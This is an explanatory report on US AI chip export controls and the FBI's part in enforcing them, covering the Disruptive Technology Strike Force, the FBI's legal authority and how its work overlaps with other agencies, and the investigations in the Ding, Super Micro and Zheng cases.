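# The FBI's role in the Disruptive Technology Strike Force and in AI export enforcement

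## The strike force and the export controls it enforces

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force is a joint effort of the US Justice and Commerce Departments to stop China, Russia, Iran and other states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology, including artificial intelligence. It began on 16 February 2023, led by the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). NSD oversees espionage and export control prosecutions. BIS writes the export rules, issues licences and has its own enforcement agents. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is a member but not a leader. Members enforce older laws on exports, sanctions, smuggling and theft, as the strike force came with no new criminal law.

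### How an export control works

An export control is a legal rule that bars sending certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. The hard cases are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. Isostatic graphite is used in brakes and gaskets, and in nuclear fuel production. An accelerometer can help steer an airliner or a warship.

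The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. *In the 'Strike Zone'*, a September 2025 article by three lawyers in the New York Law Journal, describes its background. Congress had passed export laws in 1969 and 1979 but let both lapse repeatedly, and the government then ran the controls mostly under the president's emergency economic powers. ECRA gave the controls a permanent legal basis. It makes a wilful violation a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

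The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. Whether an exporter can ship an item freely, needs a licence, or cannot ship it at all depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it. How an AI chip (a processor for training and running AI models, in practice mostly Nvidia's) is classified depends largely on its performance. The question of who will receive the item covers the buyer's parent company as well as the buyer.

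Sanctions are separate from export controls, though prosecutors often charge violations of both in one case. The Treasury Department runs most sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular countries, organisations or people, while export controls apply to particular items.

### Why AI chips need a licence for China

BIS brought AI chips under these rules on 7 October 2022, with a rule on advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send the most capable chips to any buyer in China. The concern was again dual use. When the two departments launched the strike force four months later, they said an adversary could use supercomputing, AI and similar technologies to improve the calculations behind weapons design, speed up military and intelligence decisions, and break encryption.

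A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the update kept the China-wide licence requirement, changed the technical parameters that decide which chips it covers, and targeted circumvention. The requirement now applies to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company can no longer avoid it by taking delivery abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS restated this on 31 May 2026 because exporters had some reason for confusion. A year earlier, the agency had announced that it would not enforce new requirements from a separate AI chip framework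 of January 2025.

Until the start of 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send these chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it normally refused them. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow some sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though not the company's best. He argued that the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS put the decision into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

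The ceiling is 21,000 in "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of each operation. The chip must also be on sale in the United States already, an independent laboratory there must test it before export, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers.

Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that the revised policy relaxes review only for exports from the United States. Applications to re-export an H200 to China from a third country, or to transfer one within China, still face a presumption of denial. For example, a company can lawfully ship an H200 from California to a licensed buyer in Shanghai, but a broker who sends the same model there from Malaysia without a licence breaks the law.

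On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told a House committee that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported limited deliveries to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. By then, China was rationing the chips through import licences. Kessler had also been pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

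Commerce eased direct sales but tightened controls on indirect routes. On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule on AI chips for overseas data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as an attempt to stop companies from using third-party data centre deals to get round the controls. Chip exporters and data centres must look into who owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that those countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Diversion means sending goods to a forbidden destination after the exporter has declared a permitted one. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the licences. BIS relied on ECRA to issue the rule without the usual notice and comment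 period.

These rule changes matter to investigators because an export is a crime only if it broke the rules in force on the day. A case can therefore depend on the chip's model, its route or the date of shipment.

### Who belongs to the strike force

Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, announced the strike force during a speech in the United Kingdom. Its first co-leaders were Matthew Olsen, who ran NSD, and Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at Commerce. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, joined at the start. HSI has authority over smuggling and customs crime.

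The prosecutors came from 14 US Attorneys' Offices, the local branches of the Justice Department that bring federal cases. The Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* lists the 12 metropolitan regions where they worked: Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, San Jose, Phoenix, Portland and Washington. New York and Washington each had two offices.

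Local teams, or "cells", build the cases. In *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks* (May 2023), Olsen gave the cells the job of investigating and prosecuting violations. A group of data analysts from several agencies supported them by looking for gaps in enforcement and helping decide what to pursue first. In effect, a cell puts a district's federal prosecutors in regular contact with agents from the FBI, BIS and HSI, who might otherwise come across the same smuggling network separately.

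Some of the strike force's work happens outside court. It held events for companies in Boston, Houston and Phoenix, where officials explained how to comply with export controls and work with investigators. A manufacturer's sales staff may be the first to notice that a new customer seems suspicious.

Paul Abbate, then the FBI's deputy director, said at the strike force's launch that the bureau looked forward to "amplifying our collective capability" and called the partnership a "force multiplier" for each agency's work. He gave no number of agents or budget and named no new FBI unit. He appeared to be offering cooperation from an agency that already investigated the theft of technology.

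The strike force grew at its first anniversary, which it marked with a two-day summit in Phoenix in February 2024. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS), the criminal investigative arm of the Defense Department's inspector general, became a formal partner, and the strike force added enforcement teams in eastern North Carolina, western Texas and southern Georgia. Official counts of the teams differ slightly. Olsen spoke of 14 cells in May 2023, apparently one for each US Attorney's Office, whereas the Justice Department's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* gives 15, which matches the 12 original regions plus the three new ones.

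### The first-year record

By February 2024 the strike force had brought 14 criminal cases. The Justice Department's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024) groups them by destination, with seven concerning Russia, four China and three Iran. The table lists the goods or information at issue in each case, as prosecutors alleged at the time.

| Destination | Defendants | Goods or information at issue |
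|---|---|---|
| Russia | Ilya Kahn | Hundreds of thousands of semiconductors |
| Russia | Salimdzhon Nasriddinov, Nikolay Goltsev, Kristina Puzyreva | Dual-use electronics, including missile and drone components |
| Russia | Nikolay Grigorev and two others | Electronic components for companies linked to the military |
| Russia | Maxim Marchenko | Microelectronics with military applications |
| Russia | Arthur Petrov | Microelectronics for a supplier of weapons makers |
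| Russia | Nikolaos Bogonikolos | Components for quantum cryptography and nuclear weapons testing |
| Russia | Oleg Patsulya and a co-defendant | Aircraft technology for Russian airlines |
| China | Chenguang Gong | More than 3,600 files, some on missile detection |
| China | Liming Li | Software for advanced manufacturing |
| China | Weibao Wang | Apple source code for autonomous systems |
| China | Hans De Geetere | Accelerometers for aerospace and military systems |
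| Iran | Abolfazi and Mohammad Resa Bazzazi | Goods from suppliers to the military, aerospace and firefighting industries |
| Iran | Baoxia Liu and three others | Parts for drones and ballistic missiles |
| Iran | Xiangjiang Qiao | Materials for weapons of mass destruction |

None of the 14 cases concerned AI chips bound for China. Three of the four China cases were about information that employees allegedly took from American companies, and the fourth was about motion sensors. The semiconductors on the list were going to Russia. Yet Monaco had called AI the "ultimate disruptive technology" and named it the strike force's top enforcement priority, in a speech at Oxford that the law firm Steptoe quotes in its review of the first year.

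The gap is less damning than it looks, because the chip controls were only four months old when the strike force began and export investigations are slow. Steptoe notes that the first five cases, which officials announced together in May 2023, generally grew out of investigations that predated the strike force. Some of the 14 cases would therefore probably have gone ahead without the strike force, which makes them a poor measure of what it accomplished.

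Only two of those first five cases included charges under ECRA. In the others, prosecutors charged smuggling, fraud, money laundering, sanctions and trade secret offences. Several defendants have since pleaded guilty, including Puzyreva to conspiring to launder money and Gong to one count of trade secret theft. In April 2025, two conspirators in the aircraft case, where the goods included braking technology, received prison sentences, one of 70 months and the other of two years.

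BIS can also act without a court. In the first year it placed 29 entities, including airlines, freight forwarders and defence companies, under temporary denial orders, which bar them from exporting or receiving items subject to the regulations. These orders don't require an arrest, so they are useful against companies that US law enforcement can't reach.

### Stolen AI secrets: Wang and Ding

In its early years, the strike force handled AI through cases about the theft of designs and code. The first was against Weibao Wang, a former Apple employee. In May 2023 prosecutors charged him over an alleged scheme to steal source code and other information about Apple's autonomous systems. They alleged that he had left Apple to develop self-driving cars for the US subsidiary of a company based in China. Wang left for China after agents searched his home, so the charges remain allegations. Steptoe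 credits the FBI, BIS and HSI with cooperating on the five cases from May 2023, including Wang's.

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files into a personal cloud account. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, prosecutors told the jury that he pasted documents into a note-taking app and saved them as PDFs. The files described Google's own AI processors, its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

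Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft, and in February 2025 a grand jury returned a wider indictment with seven counts of that crime and seven of economic espionage. Olsen cited the strike force at the time of the arrest. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* describes the February 2025 action as coordinated through the strike force and lists the FBI as the only investigating agency.

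On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

That distinction lasted less than seven months. Economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence of this was too thin and acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and had written that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors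 had treated this as evidence of intent to help the state. Chhabria thought it suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to hand the secrets to anyone who did.

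The seven theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison; each count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today reports $25,000 in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

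In October the State Department targeted Ding's financial connections by imposing sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities of the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and a spokesman linked the sanctions to the Justice Department and FBI investigation, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The acquittal did not prevent the sanctions, because the sanctions law covers significant theft of trade secrets whether or not a foreign government benefits.

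The result is mixed for the FBI. Its agents proved to a jury that Ding had stolen a large amount of AI technology, and the judge upheld that finding, but not the link to the Chinese state that had made it an espionage case. Ding was charged under trade secret law rather than export control law, and he was not accused of shipping any chips.

### The strike force after January 2025

The Biden administration created the strike force. One of its close partners, Task Force KleptoCapture, enforced sanctions and export restrictions against Russia and had worked on all seven of the first-year Russia cases. Attorney General Pamela Bondi disbanded KleptoCapture in February 2025, after the change of president. An observer at a BIS conference that year described the new priorities by saying that enforcement against China was "hot, Russia not so much".

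The strike force itself continued, at least for a time. The department credited it with the wider Ding indictment in February 2025 and, in April, with charges over American parts for Iranian drones. In September, the New York Law Journal article described it as still operating and counted at least twenty charged cases since the launch, more than half of them with Russia as the final destination. The goods it lists include semiconductors and integrated circuits, but no AI chips bound for China.

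No official source from 2026 seems to mention the strike force. The department had credited it with Ding's indictment but left it out when announcing his conviction in January. The department also left it out in March when announcing the Super Micro and Zheng cases, two prosecutions over AI chips allegedly meant for China. Press officers could have omitted the name for many reasons, and the strike force's cells may still be meeting, but the 2026 chip cases can't simply be credited to it. Even when two or three of the FBI, BIS and HSI work on a case, that doesn't show the strike force was involved, because they could investigate smuggling together before 2023 and don't need a strike force to do so now.

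## The FBI's authority and its division of work with other agencies

The FBI can investigate export crimes because a wilful breach of Commerce's rules is a federal crime, and the bureau may investigate any federal crime that the law doesn't reserve for another agency. BIS has its own agents, but it isn't solely responsible for investigating violations.

### Where the authority comes from

The FBI's broadest authority comes from a Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR 0.85(a). Federal law lets the attorney general investigate any federal crime, and the regulation assigns that job to the FBI director. The Code of Federal Regulations text, *General functions* (2005), makes an exception for cases "exclusively assigned to another investigative agency".

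The Department of Justice replaced "specifically" with "exclusively" in November 2004. Read strictly, the earlier word could have kept the FBI out of any field that Congress had specifically given to another agency, including exports. The department announced the change in *Delegations of Authority; Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2004), explaining that the old wording had caused confusion and that the exception was meant only as an "internal management tool".

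No agency has exclusive responsibility for export crimes, as the FBI noted on a web page about counterproliferation, the effort to stop the spread of weapons and the technology behind them. The page, archived in December 2020, cites section 0.85(a) as the bureau's mandate to investigate violations of the Export Administration Regulations.

A second paragraph, 0.85(d), gives the FBI the lead in counterintelligence, which means detecting and stopping foreign spying. It goes back to a September 1939 directive in which President Franklin Roosevelt put the bureau in charge of investigating espionage and sabotage. The 2004 version adds potential violations of four export and sanctions laws, where they relate to "any foreign counterintelligence matter". The four include the old Export Administration Act but not ECRA, which Congress passed 14 years later. The omission probably matters little, because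 the four laws are only examples and 0.85(a) covers ECRA crimes.

The third source is Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 to set out the duties of the US intelligence agencies. George W. Bush's *Further Amendments to Executive Order 12333, United States Intelligence Activities* (2008) updated it. Under the order, the FBI director coordinates counterintelligence inside the United States, and other agencies must coordinate their own counterintelligence work there with the bureau. The FBI (2026) still relied on the order in its fiscal year 2027 budget request.

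This doesn't give the FBI control of every export case. A BIS agent investigating a company that lied about its customer doesn't need the FBI's permission. But if the customer turns out to be a front for Chinese intelligence, and the agent wants to run an informant against it, the agent has to coordinate with the FBI. A link to a foreign government can also make other tools available. NSD lawyers can ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to authorise intelligence collection, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget*.

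Some members of Congress want to reduce the FBI's counterintelligence role. The House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would put the director of national intelligence in charge of all US counterintelligence, according to The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies*. A committee spokesperson said the FBI could still run its own investigations. The committee's bill for fiscal year 2027, which it approved in July 2026, also contains counterintelligence reforms, ExecutiveGov reports. Even if the FBI lost its lead role in spying cases, 0.85(a) would still let it investigate export crimes.

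### The units that handle export cases

The FBI runs its export cases mainly through its counterintelligence program. In July 2011 it set up a Counterproliferation Center at headquarters to manage all its counterproliferation investigations. The center combined scientific expertise from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, operational expertise from the Counterintelligence Division, and analysts from the Directorate of Intelligence. It also gave field offices information about smuggling networks, which often span several cities and countries.

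It isn't clear whether the center still exists, and the FBI may have moved its work elsewhere. The FBI's March 2026 list of headquarters divisions doesn't include the center, but that proves little because it was never a division. The 2011 arrangement has changed at least in part, because the weapons of mass destruction programme, one of the center's three parent units, is now part of the Counterterrorism Division.

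Roman Rozhavsky, who speaks for the bureau in the 2026 chip cases, heads the Counterintelligence and Espionage Division. The FBI (2026) used that name in a March video, but its budget request from the same month uses the older name, Counterintelligence Division. Rozhavsky joined in 2006 and specialised in keeping American technology from foreign adversaries, according to *Roman Rozhavsky*, a biography from INSA, an association of intelligence professionals. The division has had a China section that covered both technology transfer and espionage. Robert Kissane, who once ran it, describes his career in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*.

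The FBI therefore treats chip smuggling as related to spying. In its budget request, it describes companies that profit from evading export controls as part of the foreign intelligence threat.

### What each agency can do

HSI, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has statutory authority to investigate violations of all US export control laws, including ECRA, according to ICE's *Counter-Proliferation Investigations*. The FBI, BIS and HSI can therefore all pursue the same crime. They differ more in how they come across a case and what they can do about it.

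| Agency | Main powers | What tends to start a case | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates federal crimes and foreign spying; collects intelligence inside the United States | Informants, intelligence, tips | Cannot issue licences or impose Commerce's penalties |
| BIS | Writes export rules, decides on licences, investigates violations, imposes fines and export bans | Licence applications, shipping records, checks on buyers, company disclosures | Cannot bring criminal charges; does not lead counterintelligence |
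| HSI | Investigates export and smuggling crimes with customs and border search powers | Cargo seizures, tips from manufacturers | Cannot issue licences or impose Commerce's penalties |
| DCIS | Investigates crimes that affect the Defense Department | Suspected fraud or technology theft involving military suppliers | Needs a link to the Defense Department; cannot issue licences |

HSI's border powers are particularly useful because customs officers can generally search outbound cargo without a warrant. HSI also visits American manufacturers to explain the export rules and ask for help spotting suspicious buyers.

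A case from December 2024 illustrates when DCIS gets involved. Prosecutors accused a Chinese national of conspiring to send China about 70 drawings of military technology without a licence, and of supplying the Defense Department with Chinese magnets for aviation systems. The Pentagon's investigators had reason to take part because the department was both an alleged victim of fraud and the owner of sensitive technology. DCIS worked with HSI, the FBI and three other agencies.

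Federal prosecutors, not the four agencies in the table, decide whether to bring criminal charges. NSD's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section supervises export cases across the country. If prosecutors decline a case, BIS can still punish a company through its own administrative process.

### One shipment through the system

Suppose a distributor in California sells 50 servers containing Nvidia B200 chips to a data centre company in Malaysia. A Chinese firm secretly owns the buyer and plans to move the servers to Shenzhen.

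BIS should hear about the deal first, because the distributor needs a licence. Licensing staff would look at who owns the buyer and how it will use the servers. But the distributor might hide the owner, or describe the servers as ordinary computers and never apply.

The next chance to catch the shipment is at the port. An officer from Customs and Border Protection, which inspects cargo, might open a crate and find that the contents don't match the paperwork. HSI could then investigate the distributor, or let the crate travel on under surveillance to find out who collects it. HSI and Taiwanese investigators tracked a weapons shipment this way in a case that led to five arrests in 2024.

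The FBI might know nothing about the crate but have an informant who has heard the Chinese firm discussing its Malaysian subsidiary. Its agents could use a court order to get the distributor's messages and bank records. If they found that a Chinese government agency was behind the purchase, the case would also become a counterintelligence matter. DCIS would probably not join the case unless the distributor also supplied the Pentagon.

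Once the servers reach Malaysia, American agents can't seize them on their own authority. The FBI could ask the Malaysian police for help through its legal attachés, who have 63 main offices around the world. BIS could issue a temporary denial order against the buyer. Prosecutors would have to decide whether they could prove that the distributor broke the law wilfully. A salesperson who believed the buyer's lies might have a good defence.

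### The case for and against overlap

In this example, HSI and the FBI could each build half a case without knowing about the other's investigation. The Export Enforcement Coordination Center exists partly to prevent that. President Obama created it by executive order in 2010. HSI runs it, with deputy directors from the FBI and Commerce, and 24 agencies have representatives there. The agencies use it to share information and avoid duplicating work.

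BIS and HSI also signed an agreement of their own on 26 March 2025 to work together more closely and make greater use of powers under ECRA, according to Guidepost Solutions' *Export Control Crackdown* (2025). The FBI isn't a party to it. Between them, BIS and HSI have the licence records and the border powers, so they may not need the FBI for a simple smuggling case. The FBI has more to add when the buyer has links to a foreign government or when the best evidence comes from an informant.

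In 2007, the FBI made a similar argument for its involvement, calling itself "uniquely situated" to pursue export violations with a counterintelligence link and citing successful investigations with Commerce and ICE. Such joint cases are reasonable evidence that the agencies can combine their powers, but they don't prove that one agency would have failed alone.

When the Justice Department rewrote the FBI's authority in 2004, it acknowledged that the limits had confused the agencies. It made the FBI's authority clearer and broader but didn't divide up the work, so the risk of duplication remained. In 2010, the government needed a coordination center with 24 agencies to manage that risk.

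Overlap also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the FBI to report to the attorney general on all its activities, whereas BIS answers to the commerce secretary and HSI to the secretary of homeland security. If each agency saw part of the evidence and the chips still reached China, only the president would be in charge of all three agencies.

For AI chips, the overlap still seems worthwhile despite its drawbacks. The first clue can come from a licence application, a cargo inspection or an informant, and no single agency is well placed to catch all three. But the agencies also need staff to follow up the clues.

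### Staff and money

The FBI doesn't appear to publish how many export cases it investigates or how many agents work on them. Its budget request places export enforcement within counterintelligence and puts the details of the planned counterintelligence increase in a classified annex. Outsiders therefore have to judge the FBI's capacity from broader figures.

The number of FBI employees working on immigration rose from 279 just before President Trump took office in January 2025 to more than 6,500 by September, according to The Intercept's *FBI Redirected a Quarter of Staff to Target Immigrants* (2026). Some of them may have spent only part of the day on it, so the bureau may not have lost the equivalent of 6,500 full-time workers from other duties.

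Nearly a quarter of FBI agents were working on immigration enforcement in October 2025, according to FBI data that Senator Mark Warner obtained and Axios reported in *FBI reassigns nearly one-quarter of agents to help ICE* (2025). The figure counts only agents who spent at least half their time on that work, and some of them came from counterintelligence, according to the Daily Herald. Former agents told The Bulwark that specialists on China, Russia and Iran were taking turns on immigration cases.

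The pressure apparently continued into 2026. In October, *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) attributed the cuts to Trump and FBI Director Kash Patel's focus on violent crime and immigration. Patel had also fired scores of agents and field-office leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The FBI told The Intercept that it "continuously assesses and realigns our resources" to keep Americans safe.

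The bureau has asked Congress for an extra $73.2 million and 154 positions for counterintelligence in the 2027 fiscal year, including 90 agents. It has also asked for an extra $311.7 million and 686 positions to fight violent crime. The counterintelligence money would help only if Congress approved it and the new agents stayed on that work.

HSI has competing duties too. HSI and the FBI jointly lead task forces against cartels and foreign gangs, and more than 9,000 federal agents, other officers and analysts from various agencies work on those task forces. NSD has requested $123 million and 325 positions for 2027, with no programme increases.

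None of these figures measures how many agents stopped working on export cases, and the FBI still took part in major chip investigations in 2026. Transfers may do more harm to cases that haven't started than to advanced investigations, which already have documents and suspects. A new case may depend on an informant who trusts a particular agent, and if that agent leaves, the FBI may never hear about the shipment.

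## How an investigation becomes a prosecution

To bring an export case, prosecutors need evidence of where the goods were going and evidence that the people involved knew they were breaking the law. According to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), the highest-profile case over AI chips involves Super Micro Computer, a California server maker. The FBI, BIS and NSD investigated the case. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty, and Liaw denies the charges.

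Six days later the Justice Department announced charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who allegedly tried to buy servers for China but never received any. BIS, DCIS, HSI and the FBI investigated that case.

### The first lead

The Zheng case began in early 2024, when BIS received an anonymous email alleging that English's company was trying to ship restricted hardware to China through another country. The sender included screenshots of emails between English, Zheng and others, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

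A tip like this gives agents names to check. BIS can see whether anyone has applied for a licence, and the FBI can search its own files and ask its informants. Prosecutors usually get involved when agents need a subpoena or search warrant.

The Justice Department did not explain in either of its two announcements of the Super Micro charges what first made investigators suspicious. The company's compliance staff had doubts early on, and they held up shipments and began audits as one customer in Southeast Asia bought more and more servers, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. They may not have reported their doubts to the government.

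### Following the goods and the money

Prosecutors call the Southeast Asian customer "Company-1". They allege that Liaw and Chang told its executives what to order, while brokers lined up the real buyers in China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the route. Workers often assembled the servers in the United States. Super Micro sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

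This is transshipment, the routing of goods through a third country. It isn't illegal in itself, so the case depends on what the parties claimed about the end user, the organisation that would use the servers. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. They also helped produce false leases suggesting it had enough data centre space for everything it was buying, according to the summary of the indictment.

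Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Some news reports wrongly treat that figure as the value of the servers diverted to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that "massive quantities" went there over the whole scheme, but they haven't given a total.

Investigators could also trace Company-1's payments. These passed through banks in the Southern District of New York, which probably helps explain why Manhattan prosecutors brought a case about a California company. The FBI's New York counterintelligence and cyber division worked on the investigation with help from the bureau's San Francisco office, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District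 of New York.

Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) shows in more detail how agents trace a shipment. In the sworn complaint, Tyler Fox, a BIS special agent, accused Benlin Yuan, the president of an IT company in Virginia, of joining a network that was smuggling Nvidia chips to China. BIS, HSI and the FBI were investigating the network.

In May 2025 a logistics company's representative told agents about pallets of Nvidia hardware in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent went there and watched two men cover the Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that apparently doesn't exist. One of them said the new labels were for "export purposes".

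Agents then examined the export records. Exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for any item that needs a licence. A New York shipping company had declared "adapters" bound for Canada, with no licence required. The shipping papers listed a Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient of three pallets. The supposed American seller gave an address in Colorado, but it was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company.

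The same Hong Kong company had paid at least $1.5 million to a business in Houston, which bought at least $60 million worth of Nvidia chips. The Houston business also received money from China through front companies. BIS found no licence in its files for the goods in the warehouse.

Fox mentions the FBI only once, as one of the three investigating agencies, and attributes most of the specific steps to BIS. A BIS agent would naturally know BIS's work best, and the complaint doesn't include everything the investigators knew. Still, we can't tell how much work the FBI did on a case just because it is named as an investigating agency.

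### Proving what the suspects knew

Courts generally take ECRA's wilfulness requirement to mean that the defendant must have known the conduct was unlawful, but not necessarily which regulation it broke. Agents therefore look for messages in which suspects discuss the rules and for signs that they tried to hide an export's destination.

The Super Micro indictment quotes several of Liaw's messages. In one, he urged an executive at Company-1 to speed up the orders "before May 13", when new AI chip restrictions that the government had announced in January 2025 were due to begin (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). On its own, this is weak evidence, because a salesperson who believed that Company-1 was the real customer could lawfully have rushed to beat the deadline.

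In March 2025 the executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and continued working with Chang and Sun.

Prosecutors can also use the alleged cover-up as evidence of knowledge. According to the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor to do the first inspection of Company-1. For a stricter audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which were nonworking replicas of the real machines. Sun estimated that the job would require about 100 people, along with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was elsewhere,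 at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units. "That's spectacular!" Liaw replied. The reply would be incriminating if Liaw knew the servers were fake, but an executive who thought they were real might have written the same thing. Prosecutors will need other evidence to connect Liaw to the fake servers.

The evidence against Sun is stronger. In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to check that the servers were still at Company-1's warehouse. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing dummy servers for the visit, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto them. Sun then allegedly met the officer under the name "Michael" and claimed to work for Company-1's law firm. The charges came only three months later, so investigators may already have suspected Company-1 when the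 officer arrived.

In the Zheng case, text messages are the main public evidence of what the suspects knew. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that described China as a banned country and sought companies to act as a "pass through" for customers there. Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," saying it would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. When Kelly said that other people had already heard similar things, Zheng answered that they were only talking and nobody could use it as evidence.

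That was bad legal advice. The hearsay rule, which limits the use of statements made outside court, doesn't stop prosecutors from using a defendant's own words against that defendant. It also generally allows them to use what one conspirator wrote to another to advance the plan. Zheng's message could show that the chips were meant for China and that Zheng knew this was a problem.

English's messages are more ambiguous. In one, English asked for written assurance that nothing illegal was going on, saying that the chips were "like gold" and that the sellers were strict about who got them. A defence lawyer could present this as the caution of an honest dealer. But English had also joked about faking company information, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Prosecutors could also argue that anyone who asked for such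 an assurance already suspected that something illegal was going on.

### Choosing the charges

Prosecutors can start with a criminal complaint, in which an agent swears to the facts and a judge decides whether there is probable cause. They used complaints against Yuan and in the Zheng case. For an indictment, they have to persuade a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in private. A grand jury indicted the Super Micro defendants on three counts each.

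| Charge against Liaw, Chang and Sun | What it covers | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to violate ECRA | Agreeing to export controlled goods without a licence | 20 years |
| Conspiracy to smuggle goods from the United States | Agreeing to send goods out of the country illegally | 5 years |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Agreeing to obstruct the government's work by deceit | 5 years |

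The third charge doesn't require the government to have lost money. Deceiving a BIS inspector with dummy servers could be enough. Smuggling itself, as opposed to conspiring to smuggle, carries up to ten years in prison. These are maximums, and judges often impose much shorter sentences. Ding, for example, was sentenced to less than a year.

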